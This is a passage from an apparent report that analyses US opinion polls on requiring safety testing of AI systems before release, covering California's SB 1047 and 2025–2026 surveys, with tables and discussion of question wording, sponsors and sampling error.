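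Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and asked for a future bill on AI that makes critical decisions or operates in high-risk settings, according to Fortune (2024). That scope is much closer to PPC's proposal than to SB 1047. Someone among PPC's 81% could therefore have agreed with the veto. After the veto, CalChamber said the bill would have stifled innovation, and repeated that efforts to regulate AI safety were critical.

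### Polls by the bill's supporters

David Binder Research ran the first of these polls from 18 to 22 May, interviewing 800 likely California voters by phone and online. It drew them from the official list of registered voters, which is a sounder basis for a sample than an opt-in panel. Its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports that 77% supported a proposal to make companies test the most powerful systems before release and add safeguards if the tests showed a risk of catastrophe. Support rose to 82% after the interviewers gave more information on the bill's core provisions. The published summary mentions no arguments against the bill and omits both the share opposed and the name of the client. According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, commissioned the poll.

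Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group that also co-sponsored the bill, had YouGov put almost the same description to 1,136 registered voters nationwide from 11 to 13 September. YouGov first told them that the California legislature had passed the bill and that it could have national effects because so many AI companies are based there. The group's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) shows that 78% supported the bill, including 54% who strongly supported it, while 12% opposed it and 10% were not sure. The margin of error was ±3.1 points.

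YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, without offering a "not sure" option. This time 80% chose signing and 20% chose rejection. The sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, put the 80% figure in the headline of its press release, *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024).

Because the same people answered both questions, the poll shows what can happen when a pollster removes the "not sure" option. Support rose by two points, from 78% to 80%, and opposition by eight, so most of the undecided seem to have moved to "reject it". The 2023 polls on a federal agency suggested the same tendency, but they used different samples. Removing the option therefore did little to inflate support, but the first question gives the better measure of opposition.

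The two polls agree closely, even though one sampled California in May and the other the whole country in September. This is good evidence that about three-quarters of voters liked the policy as its sponsors described it. Their description was broadly accurate about testing, but it paired a frightening list of dangers with "reasonable safeguards", and nothing in it suggested that the bill might cost anything or that anyone objected to it.

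### AIPI's polls in California

AIPI asked Californians about SB 1047 at least four times between July and September. In the first poll, on 9 July, it surveyed 1,000 people online. Respondents read that supporters feared future models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also read that opponents called this fearmongering and warned that red tape would drive companies out of the state and hit small and open-source developers hardest. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) shows 59% in support, 20% opposed and 22% not sure, with a margin of error of ±5.2 points.

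Support was lower when AIPI asked what politicians should do. 47% wanted their state representatives to vote for the bill, 15% wanted them to vote against it, and 38% were not sure. When asked about Newsom, 52% wanted him to sign it, 14% wanted him to veto it, and 34% were unsure. Among those with an opinion, 79% wanted him to sign, almost the same as YouGov's 80%.

In the next poll, on 4 and 5 August, support was 65% and opposition 25%, according to AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*. AIPI also asked about Anthropic's proposal to hold companies liable only after a catastrophe. It found that 17% agreed with the proposal, while 69% wanted the law to enforce safety standards before any harm. This result is more relevant to the case for mandatory testing than most questions about the bill, because testing is useful only before something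 goes wrong. However, AIPI's wording contrasted the safer-sounding choice with the words "catastrophic harm", which may have widened the gap.

AIPI's polls found 59% support in July, 65% in early August and, according to The American Prospect, 70% in late August. The first increase is not clear evidence of growing enthusiasm, because opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%. Among those with an opinion, support hardly changed, going from 75% to 72%. Fewer people were undecided in early August, either because the bill was in the news or because AIPI had changed its sample or questions.

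### The opponents' poll

The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll that instead found more opposition to SB 1047 than support. The research firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely California voters online from 9 to 12 August, with a stated margin of error of ±3.09 points. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that 28% supported the bill, 46% opposed it and 26% were neutral. The memo gives the full wording of the questions but does not name the client.

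Before asking for a view, the pollster made three points about the bill:

- It would create a state agency to determine how AI models could be developed.
- Small startups could have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out orders from "state bureaucrats".
- Some people said that such burdensome rules could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California.

Respondents read nothing about testing or the dangers the bill was meant to prevent. In the previous question, they had read an estimate that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

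Wiener called the poll a "push poll", meaning one that tries to change opinion while pretending to measure it, and said it described a made-up bill. The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill, and pointed to its financial penalties. The Chamber was partly right, since the bill did include penalties and, in early August, still included a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. The poll's reference to small startups is much harder to defend, because the bill applied only to developers who spent over $100 million on training a model.

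The Chamber and the bill's sponsors each polled voters using only their own arguments. The Chamber's wording was less accurate, but its poll is still useful because it tested the message a campaign against the bill would have used. Voters who heard only about fines, bureaucracy and lost jobs leaned against the bill, though fewer than half opposed it. The poll did not measure whether Californians wanted companies to test their models.

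### A poll that both sides wrote

After criticism of its earlier polls, AIPI designed one with Dean Ball, a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center who was sceptical of regulating AI. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters online on 13 and 14 September, with a margin of error of ±3.5 points. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives three results, each after respondents had received more information:

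- After a description of the bill and a short argument from each side, 62% supported it and 25% opposed it.
- After fuller arguments, 54% agreed more with its proponents and 28% with its opponents. The opponents' case was that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry, that laws should deal with present harms, and that long-term risks were a matter for Washington.
- After a list of prominent people and organisations on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics, while 19% were unsure.

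The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. Part of this could be due to the change of question, because a voter can support a bill and still think its opponents argue better. The names on each side probably mattered too. The list of supporters included Elon Musk, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the *Los Angeles Times*, while the critics included Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. These names gave Democratic voters a reason to doubt a bill that most of them had liked at first, and the lead fell most among Democrats.

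This is the most credible of the California polls, since an opponent of the bill helped write the questions. But it is limited as evidence on testing, because its description of the bill mentioned safety protocols, audits, certification and a new state board, but not tests before release. Testing came up only in the last question, as one of the supporters' arguments.

### Support for testing and support for the bill

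AIPI's July poll asked the same 1,000 Californians about SB 1047 as a whole and about individual parts of it. Requiring companies to test large models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm had 67% support and 11% opposition, compared with 59% and 20% for the whole bill. (The announcement, *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, puts support for the testing requirement at 73%, apparently by mistake, since the full results show that figure for emergency shutdown.) Among people with an opinion, 86% supported the testing requirement and 75% supported the bill. Support on the same measure was 87% for YouGov's national question, which was mostly about testing.

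Other parts of the bill were less popular than testing. Only 53% supported the Frontier Model Division, and 34% were not sure about it. A voter could want the tests and dislike the new office. But AIPI included the opponents' arguments in its question on the bill and not in its questions on the parts, so those arguments may explain some of the difference between 59% and 67%.

Voters also had to decide whether a state, rather than the federal government, should pass such a law. The Chamber's poll found that 51% thought the federal government should make policy on safe AI development, while 25% preferred the state. In AIPI's joint poll with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, while 34% wanted to leave regulation to the federal government. Much of the difference is probably due to the condition that Congress did nothing. Voters who wanted a federal law could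 have opposed SB 1047 while supporting a national testing mandate, which no poll on the bill alone could detect.

Support for the bill was therefore weaker than support for testing, and more sensitive to what people heard. In every poll where pollsters gave both sides' arguments, more Californians sided with the bill's supporters than with its opponents, but the lead ranged from 54 points in AIPI's early August poll (70% to 16%) to 15 points in AIPI's joint poll with Ball. Opposition to testing itself was only 11% or 12% when pollsters asked about it most directly, but they gave no objections to it. PPC found 19% opposition after giving respondents ten arguments and no "not sure" option. A national campaign against a federal testing law would presumably raise opposition above 12%, but the 2024 polls do not show by how much.

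### The results for 2024

A dash in this table means that the pollster's published summary, or the news report of the poll, gives no figure. Where a source gives figures only for the two sides, the last column shows the remainder.

| Date (2024) | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Wording in brief | Support | Oppose, or chose the rival | Not sure or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 February | PPC | Itself | 3,610 registered voters, online | AI that makes important decisions must pass tests before use | 81% | 19% | 0% |
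| 19–21 March | YouGov | Itself | 1,043 adult citizens, online | Regulate algorithms in high-stakes decisions | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| 18–22 May | David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely California voters, phone and online | Test the most powerful systems before release | 77% | – | – |
| 1–5 June | AIPI | Itself | 1,481 voters, online | Safety mandates with government certification, or self-regulation (format unclear) | 80% | 24% | – |
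| 26–27 June | Data for Progress | Accountable Tech (publisher) | 1,225 likely voters, online | No federal money for AI research until a testing law passes, or fund it regardless | 73% | 18% | 9% |
| Late June | AIPI | Itself | 1,040 voters | Use US lead to enforce restrictions and testing, or build as fast as possible | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| 9 July | AIPI | Itself | 1,000 Californians, online | SB 1047, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | 22% |
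| 9 July | AIPI | Itself | 1,000 Californians, online | Test large models for catastrophic abilities | 67% | 11% | 22% |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | Itself | 1,000 California voters, online | SB 1047 as then written | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely California voters, online | SB 1047, as a new agency with fines for startups | 28% | 46% | 26% |
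| Late August | AIPI | Itself | Californians | SB 1047 | 70% | – | – |
| 11–13 September | YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters, online | SB 1047, as a requirement to test and add safeguards | 78% | 12% | 10% |
| 11–13 September | YouGov | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters, online | Newsom should sign SB 1047, or reject it | 80% | 20% | Not offered |
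| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters, online | SB 1047, with short arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters, online | Agree more with proponents or opponents, after fuller arguments | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | AIPI | 1,018 likely California voters, online | Agree more with supporters or critics, after a list of names | 48% | 33% | 19% |

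## Polls in 2025, after federal policy turned against AI regulation

In 2025 the federal government moved away from regulating AI, while polls still showed large majorities in favor of safety requirements before release. Support was between 73% and 86% on every question about such a requirement except one, where the alternative was a temporary ban on larger AI systems. In the year's main polls, pollsters asked about certification by a government board, minimum safety standards, proof of safety, regulation like that for drugs, or tests of programs that make decisions about people, but none asked simply whether the law should require companies to test advanced models before releasing them.

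### The change in policy

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending the duty to report red-team results. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the plan recommended against government regulation of AI on the grounds that it would make it harder for the United States to become the world's dominant force in the technology.

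Some members of Congress also wanted to stop the states from regulating AI. Demand Progress' *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) mentions a proposal by Republican Senator Ted Cruz that would have blocked enforcement of all state and local AI laws for a decade. In November, Republicans were trying to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill.

Despite the federal turn against AI regulation, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September. It would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for evaluation before release. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. None of the poll questions below describes this bill, and pollsters had finished most of the year's surveys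 before it was introduced.

### Permission to release a model

AIPI surveyed 1,228 people online from 19 to 21 January for Transformer, a publication about AI, so Trump revoked Biden's order while the poll was under way. The survey described three policies:

- **Ban:** nobody could build systems larger than those already in existence until further research had proved that larger ones would be safe.
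- **No regulation:** users would be responsible for any illegal use of a model, and its producer would face no additional rules.
- **Safety mandates:** a company could release its most advanced models only after a government board had certified that it had properly accounted for extreme risks, including bioweapons and cyberattacks.

AIPI then offered these policies in pairs. Respondents preferred mandates to no regulation by 73% to 7%, and mandates to a ban by 58% to 20%. They also preferred a ban to no regulation, by 48% to 18%, though a third were unsure.

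The share choosing the mandates fell by 15 points when the alternative changed from no regulation to a ban, although the description of the mandates stayed the same. The 20% who chose the ban preferred a policy that would stop companies from even building a larger system until research had shown it to be safe.

The 73% preferred mandates to having no rules for developers, though Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* presents the figure as support for mandates. The poll had no suitable answer for people who wanted companies to test their models voluntarily with some government guidance, which had roughly been US policy. Leaving out that option probably widened the gap between 73% and 7%. When AIPI offered voluntary review as the alternative in June 2026, 22% chose it.

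AIPI gave no arguments for or against certification. Earlier in the same poll, it asked twice about compulsory cybersecurity standards for developers of advanced AI. At first, 68% supported the standards and 9% opposed them. After respondents read that the standards would protect vital systems from adversaries such as China, but also that they were burdensome and would deter innovation, 64% agreed with the supporters and 15% with the opponents. The lead fell from 59 points to 49. Objections to certification might have had a similar effect, although a government board with the power to stop a release would give opponents more to object to than a cybersecurity standard does.

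Respondents were less certain about the institutions that might carry out such a policy. At the time, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set voluntary standards for powerful models. In the poll, 56% wanted Congress to make it permanent by law, 12% did not, and 32% were unsure. Asked about a bill that would also set up testing facilities at government laboratories, 47% supported it, 16% opposed it, and 38% were unsure. More people were unsure on these questions, probably because few knew much about the institute.

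The year's highest figure comes from Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters on 24 and 25 November with a margin of error of ±2.4 points. In it, 86% wanted developers of advanced AI systems to be required to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models. Another 7% wanted to let developers decide for themselves whether their models were safe enough, and 8% were not sure. The document does not name the pollster.

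This question is close to one about testing, since someone would have to check whether a model met the standards. But it does not specify who would check, or whether they would test the model or only read the company's paperwork.

The 86% is 13 points higher than the share who chose AIPI's mandates over no regulation, mostly because more of AIPI's respondents were undecided. Among people with an opinion, 92% chose the requirement in November and 91% in January. Likely voters may be more willing to take a side than the people AIPI surveyed, or they may have found a short question about standards easier to answer than AIPI's longer descriptions.

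The earlier questions in the November poll may also have contributed to the result. In the printed order, the question on standards comes just after questions on whether respondents trusted technology companies to prioritise safety (70% did not) and whether large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy (78% thought so). If the pollster kept that order, most respondents had just criticised the companies when they read the option of letting companies judge their own models.

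The same poll suggests that the result does not reflect a general preference for regulation. On business as a whole, 45% of voters worried more that the government would regulate too much and 44% that it would regulate too little. On AI, 21% worried more about too much regulation and 68% about too little.

### Tests before use

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) ran its survey from 30 July to 7 August, shortly after the AI Action Plan appeared. As in 2024, respondents read a briefing and then rated five arguments on each side. PPC's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that 79% of 1,202 adults favoured requiring new AI programs to pass tests before general use, and 20% opposed it.

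The proposal was much the same as in 2024. It covered only programs that make important decisions about people, and any program that failed could not go into general use.

PPC calls this a "government-run test" in its summary, but it asked respondents about a test run by either the government or an independent tester verified by the government. Some of the 79% may have had the independent tester in mind, since many people who want independent experts to test AI do not want the government to do it.

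Each of the five opposing arguments convinced a majority of respondents. The argument closest to the White House's position, that excessive caution would hurt innovation, convinced 60%, and the argument for leaving testing to the industry convinced 64%. The objection about giving federal bureaucrats too much power was again the most effective, convincing 69%.

The supporting arguments did better, with 77% to 84% of respondents finding each one convincing. One of the two or three most persuasive was that companies cut corners on safety testing to beat competitors to market. The difference was larger in the share who found an argument "very convincing", which was at least 33% for every supporting argument and at most 25% for every opposing one.

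The argument about bureaucrats convinced 69% of the sample and 79% favoured the proposal, so at least 48% found the objection convincing and still wanted the tests. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), director Steven Kull describes the public as wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI, which is a fair reading of these answers.

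Some of the support was again lukewarm. Only 70% rated the proposal above "just tolerable", so at least 9% favoured it but rated it no higher than that.

Like its predecessor, the survey is only indirect evidence of views on advanced models. It introduced the testing proposal as a response to harm from programs already in use. Its briefing also mentioned that criminals or terrorists might use powerful AI to take down energy grids, and that some experts feared losing control of highly capable systems. But it called these concerns "long term or hypothetical", added that other experts thought them exaggerated, and said the survey would return to them later.

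The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults from 29 September to 5 October for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. About as many supported regulation "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment".

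Respondents rated each of these approaches separately on a scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", so they could support several. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists regulating AI like software as the third most popular approach, ahead of an immediate pause on development, which had 64% support. At least 64% must therefore have supported regulating AI like software. If about 73% supported regulating it like drugs, more than a third of the sample must have supported both.

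Those two approaches are very different because companies can usually sell software without showing a regulator any test results. Many respondents seem to have approved of anything that sounded like regulation. The survey is good evidence that they found drug-style testing acceptable, but weaker evidence that they preferred it to lighter rules.

The survey also described "expert-level" AI that could run companies and do research without human guidance, and "superhuman" AI that could improve itself and outmanoeuvre human organisations. Respondents rated possible benefits, such as curing diseases, and risks, including human extinction. The questions on regulation come after this material in the published slides. If respondents saw them in the same order, the answers reflect opinions about hypothetical future systems from people who had just considered the risk of human extinction.

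Other results from the survey attracted more attention, but they concern limits on developing AI rather than mandatory testing before release. For example, 64% believed that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable.

### Proof of safety

The Bullfinch Group, a polling firm, surveyed 2,000 adults online for Demand Progress from 6 to 11 September. In this poll, also described in the first section, 76% of adults and 79% of registered voters said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, while 12% of adults and 10% of registered voters answered "no". Demand Progress' press release gave only the 79% figure.

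Both figures are correct. The 79% covers only registered voters, who made up 1,700 of the 2,000 respondents. The figure for the whole sample is three points lower, which implies that only about 60% of the other 300 answered "yes". Polls of voters may therefore slightly overstate public support, though 300 people are too few to measure the difference well.

The published order of the questions could have raised support. In the Demand Progress results, the question on proof of safety comes directly after one on whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three percent answered "yes" to that earlier question. But at least 13% of adults wanted proof of safety without having answered "yes", so fear of such uses does not explain all of the support.

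Demand Progress had led a campaign against Cruz's proposal to block state laws, so it had an interest in showing that the public wanted regulation. Its question on proof mentioned no drawbacks. Another question in the same poll mentioned slower AI progress as a drawback, and the result was much closer. Of the adults polled, 54% prioritized more government oversight even if AI progress slowed, 23% preferred faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure.

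Slower progress is probably not the only reason for the fall from 76% to 54%, because the second question was also about the government, which the first did not mention. Someone who wants companies to prove their products safe may still doubt that officials are the right people to supervise them.

### Who should do the testing

Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project shows the same reservation about the government. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults online in April and May (Uchida, 2025, *Key takeaways on Americans’ use and knowledge of and trust in AI*). It recruits its panel by random selection, which is a sounder method than the opt-in sampling that most AI polls use.

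As the first section reported, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to do it. People could choose more than one answer, and at least 20% chose both independent experts and the government.

Gallup asked who should test AI, not whether the law should require testing, so neither the 72% for independent experts nor the 48% for the government measures support for a testing mandate. Respondents could choose independent experts whether they thought companies should hire them voluntarily or Congress should require it. The 48% may also leave out some supporters of a mandate, since a law can require testing without having the government do it.

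Vigers and Lall report that, on a separate question in the survey, 97% of adults agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. But they disagreed about who should make the rules. Some 54% chose the government, 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, and 16% would let each company write its own. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer here too.

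If everyone answered both questions, between 26% and 54% of the sample chose both independent testing and government rules, though these people did not necessarily want the rules to include testing. Still, the range suggests that some people who want independent tests would be content for the industry to organise them.

Gallup also found that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. These results look very different from Bullfinch's 54% to 23%, though both questions mentioned slower progress as the downside.

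One likely reason is that Gallup asked about maintaining rules, while Bullfinch asked about having more government oversight. Keeping existing rules sounds modest, and respondents may have thought more rules existed than actually did. Data security is also a familiar concern, even to people who may not have thought about the safety of advanced models. Gallup did not ask which rules respondents wanted to keep, so the poll doesn't show how many of the 80% had testing in mind.

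### The results for 2025

Two other surveys covered AI, but their published results include no questions about testing. In August, YouGov asked 1,128 adult citizens about their feelings towards AI, its effects on society and jobs, and how often they used it. In December, Fox News found that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured a careful approach to developing AI, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A careful approach could include compulsory testing, voluntary testing or neither.

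The Fox News poll drew its 1,001 respondents at random from a national voter file and interviewed most of them by phone, but it had no question on testing, so it cannot be used to check the online polls' results on that subject. Of the 2025 surveys, Gallup's and Fox's had the most clearly random samples, but neither included a question on whether safety requirements before release should be mandatory. AIPI, PPC and the unnamed November pollster used online panels, and Bullfinch may have too. Bryson Gillette combined a panel with text messages and says it selected everyone at random, but does not say from what list.

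In the table below, a dash means the published results include no figure. Gallup's respondents could choose more than one tester, so the first three Gallup rows do not measure support for a mandate.

| Date (2025) | Pollster | Sponsor | Sample | Wording in brief | Support, or chose this option | Oppose, or chose the rival | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19–21 January | AIPI | AIPI, for Transformer | 1,228 people, online | Release only after a government board certifies safety, or no regulation | 73% | 7% | 20% |
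| 19–21 January | AIPI | AIPI, for Transformer | 1,228 people, online | Release only after a government board certifies safety, or a ban on larger systems | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| April–May | Gallup | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 adults, online | Independent experts should test AI before release | 72% | – | – |
| April–May | Gallup | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 adults, online | The government should test AI before release | 48% | – | – |
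| April–May | Gallup | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 adults, online | Each company should test AI before release | 37% | – | – |
| April–May | Gallup | Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 adults, online | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| 30 July–7 August | PPC | Itself | 1,202 adults, online | AI that makes important decisions must pass tests before use | 79% | 20% | 0% |
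| 6–11 September | Bullfinch Group | Demand Progress | 2,000 adults, online | Companies must prove systems safe before release | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| 6–11 September | Bullfinch Group | Demand Progress | 1,700 registered voters from the same sample | Companies must prove systems safe before release | 79% | 10% | 10% |
| 29 September–5 October | Bryson Gillette | Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, online | Regulate advanced AI like drugs, with extensive testing before deployment | About 73% | – | – |
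| 24–25 November | Not named | Demand Progress (publisher) | 2,257 likely voters, online | Advanced models must meet national safety standards before release, or developers decide | 86% | 7% | 8% |

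## Whether support has changed since 2023

Public support for testing AI before release seems to have changed little since 2023. The best evidence comes from the Program for Public Consultation (PPC), which found 81% in favour of compulsory tests in February 2024 and 79% in the summer of 2025. AIPI's polls found higher support in 2026 than in 2023 or 2025, but AIPI had changed its wording, and the share of undecided people fell as support rose. No pollster seems to have asked the same question about testing advanced models in 2023 and again later, so a change of about five points could have gone unnoticed.

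### Which results are comparable

Only repeating the same question can show whether support has changed. Monmouth found 55% support for a federal agency in January 2023, and Verasight found 89% support for independent review in June 2026. These are different policies, so the 34-point difference is not evidence that support changed.

Data for Progress repeated a question in 2023 and got the same result both times, but the question was about a federal agency, and the polls were only six months apart.

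The comparisons on testing are all less exact. The table lists the closest ones, roughly in order of how well their wording matches. Each result shows support first, then either opposition or the share who chose the rival policy.

| Question | Earlier result | Later result | Share of those with an opinion | What changed besides the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPC: AI that makes important decisions must pass tests before use | 81–19 (February 2024) | 79–20 (July–August 2025) | 81%, then 80% | Registered voters, then all adults; different panels |
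| AIPI: temporary ban on more powerful systems, or no regulation | 48–18 (January 2025) | 63–17 (June 2026) | 73%, then 79% | Question order; likely voters in 2026 |
| AIPI: safety mandates, or no regulation | 73–7 (January 2025) | 78–8 (June 2026) | 91%, then 91% | AIPI dropped certification before release; likely voters in 2026 |
| AIPI: safety mandates, or a temporary ban | 58–20 (January 2025) | 66–21 (June 2026) | 74%, then 76% | AIPI dropped certification before release; likely voters in 2026 |
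| AIPI: a safety requirement before release | 65–11 (July 2023) | 71–13 (June 2026) | 86%, then 85% | "Demonstrate safety", then "conduct safety tests"; different panels |

### PPC's question on tests

The Program for Public Consultation asked 3,610 registered voters in 2024 and 1,202 adults in 2025 about much the same proposal, after giving them a briefing and arguments from both sides. It describes support as having "barely changed".

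The arithmetic agrees. If both samples were simple random samples, the margin of error for the change would be

1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19/3,610 + 0.79 × 0.21/1,202) = 0.026

or 2.6 points. The 95% interval for the change therefore runs from about −4.6 to +0.6 points. Since it includes zero, sampling chance alone could explain the fall. PPC's own margins are slightly wider, at ±3.0 points in 2025 and up to ±1.8 in 2024, and combining them gives an interval from −5.5 to +1.5. The 2024 figure before rounding was 80.5%, so the drop between the samples was only one to two points.

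The switch from registered voters to all adults could explain even that drop. In the Bullfinch Group's September 2025 poll, support for making companies prove their systems safe was three points lower among all adults than among registered voters. If the same gap applied to PPC's question, about 82% of registered voters would have favoured the tests in 2025, and support would not have fallen.

PPC also changed its source of respondents. According to PPC, a single company, Precision Sample, supplied the 2024 sample from its own panel. The 2025 respondents came from several opt-in panels. The formula above assumes random selection, which neither sample had, so the real uncertainty is larger than 2.6 points by an unknown amount.

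PPC put other proposals to both samples, which gives some indication of whether the new sample was less keen on regulation in general. Support for government audits of AI programs already in use went from 77% to 78%, and support for making companies disclose how they trained such programs went from 72% to 74%. Neither result suggests that it was. Support for labelling deepfakes fell from 83% to 80%, and support for banning them in campaign advertisements fell from 84% to 80%. The largest fall, from 81% to 74%, was in support for a treaty against weapons that fire without human control. That fall is well outside sampling error, so the two surveys were large enough to reveal a change of that size in support for testing if there had been one.

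Opinions of the arguments changed slightly more than opinions of the policy between 2024 and 2025. The share convinced by the objection that federal officials would gain too much power rose from 66% to 69%, and the share convinced by the case for leaving tests to industry rose from 59% to 64%. The supporting arguments each convinced 81% to 87% of respondents in 2024 and 77% to 84% in 2025. Perhaps the case against testing became slightly more persuasive once the White House was making it. But the share who rated the proposal better than "just tolerable" hardly changed, from about 71% to 70%.

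The 2025 survey followed changes in the administration and in federal AI policy. Overall public support for testing held up, although Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions.

PPC's comparison covers only the 17 months or so between the surveys, so it cannot show a change during 2023 or after August 2025. It also concerns programs that decide on loans, jobs and medical care, so views on testing advanced models could have changed without affecting the result.

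### AIPI's choices in January 2025 and June 2026

AIPI's repeated questions are about advanced models. In January 2025 and June 2026, it offered respondents three policies, two at a time: safety mandates, a temporary ban on building more powerful systems, and no regulation. It gave no arguments for or against any of them in either year.

Support for the mandates rose from 73% to 78% when the alternative was no regulation, and from 58% to 66% when the alternative was a ban. The first increase is about as large as sampling error could produce, while the second is larger.

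However, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had rewritten the mandate. The January 2025 version required certification by a government board before release. The June 2026 version dropped the board, the certificate and any mention of release. Companies would still have to implement safety measures and security standards, and models would have to "incorporate guardrails" against extreme risks. AIPI also replaced cyberattacks, one of its two examples of such risks, with AI evading human control.

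The new version is a weaker measure of support for testing before release, because a company could build guardrails into a model without anyone testing them. It also dropped the government board, which may have made the mandate easier to accept, since Gallup's 2025 survey found much less enthusiasm for testing by the government than by independent experts. That change alone could explain the rise from 73% to 78%.

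AIPI made fewer changes to the wording of the choice between a ban and no regulation. The ban now applied to systems "more powerful" rather than "larger" than existing ones, but the descriptions were otherwise nearly the same. Support for the ban rose from 48% to 63%, far more than sampling error can explain. Support for no regulation was 18% in 2025 and 17% in 2026.

Question order may account for some of the 15-point rise. In the printed order of the 2025 poll, respondents chose between a ban and no regulation after questions on cybersecurity, exports and federal institutions, and before they had read about mandates. In 2026 the same choice followed a series of questions on government review, losing control of AI and the need for an "off switch", and came right after a question in which 78% picked guardrails over no regulation. Those 2026 questions may have made "no regulation" look reckless.

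The rise was in the share of people who would accept a ban if the only alternative was to leave developers unregulated. It does not mean that a ban had become more popular than lighter rules. When AIPI asked people to choose between a ban and mandates, 20% chose the ban in 2025 and 21% in 2026.

In all three choices the less popular option stayed within a point of its 2025 level, while "not sure" fell sharply:

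- from 20% to 14% for mandates or no regulation
- from 22% to 13% for mandates or a ban
- from 34% to 19% for a ban or no regulation.

The people AIPI surveyed in 2026 may simply have been more willing to take a side. AIPI described them as likely voters, which it did not do for its 2025 sample, and gave less weight to those who failed attention checks. The share answering "not sure" also fell on other subjects. On making the federal government's AI testing office permanent by law, that share fell from 32% to 20%, while support rose from 56% to 64% and opposition from 12% to 17%.

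But people may also have become more concerned about AI. The share of AIPI's respondents who were "mostly concerned" rose from 24% to 34%, and the change in sample seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. The question's position may also have contributed, since AIPI asked it first in the 2025 poll but after 13 other questions on AI in 2026.

In a summary of the June poll, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) emphasises that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative. They did so in both years. This conclusion is sounder than any claim that support for the mandates grew, because it does not depend on AIPI having asked the same question twice.

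### AIPI's questions on a single policy

The only comparison on advanced models that starts in 2023 comes from AIPI's polls of July 2023 and June 2026. In both polls, respondents read brief arguments and then said whether they supported a safety requirement before release. Support was 65% in 2023 and 71% in 2026, and opposition in those years was 11% and 13%.

Support rose six points, which only just exceeds the margin of error for the change, about five points if the two stated margins are taken at face value. Over the same period, the undecided share fell from 24% to 16% and opposition rose two points. Among people with an opinion, support was 86% in 2023 and 85% in 2026.

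Support would still have grown if people who had no view in 2023 had come to favour testing by 2026, even though the balance among people with opinions had not shifted towards it. The public had more experience of AI by then. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) puts the share of adults who use ChatGPT at 44% in February 2026, up from 18% in 2023, though the question's wording changed.

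The change of pollster is another possible explanation. YouGov conducted the 2023 poll with its own methods, while AIPI ran the 2026 poll using panels supplied by Cint. A May 2026 YouGov poll on a White House plan to vet AI models found 14% neutral, close to the 16% undecided in AIPI's June poll and below the 24% in YouGov's 2023 poll. This is a small sign that the undecided share had actually fallen, although the questions in the two YouGov polls differed.

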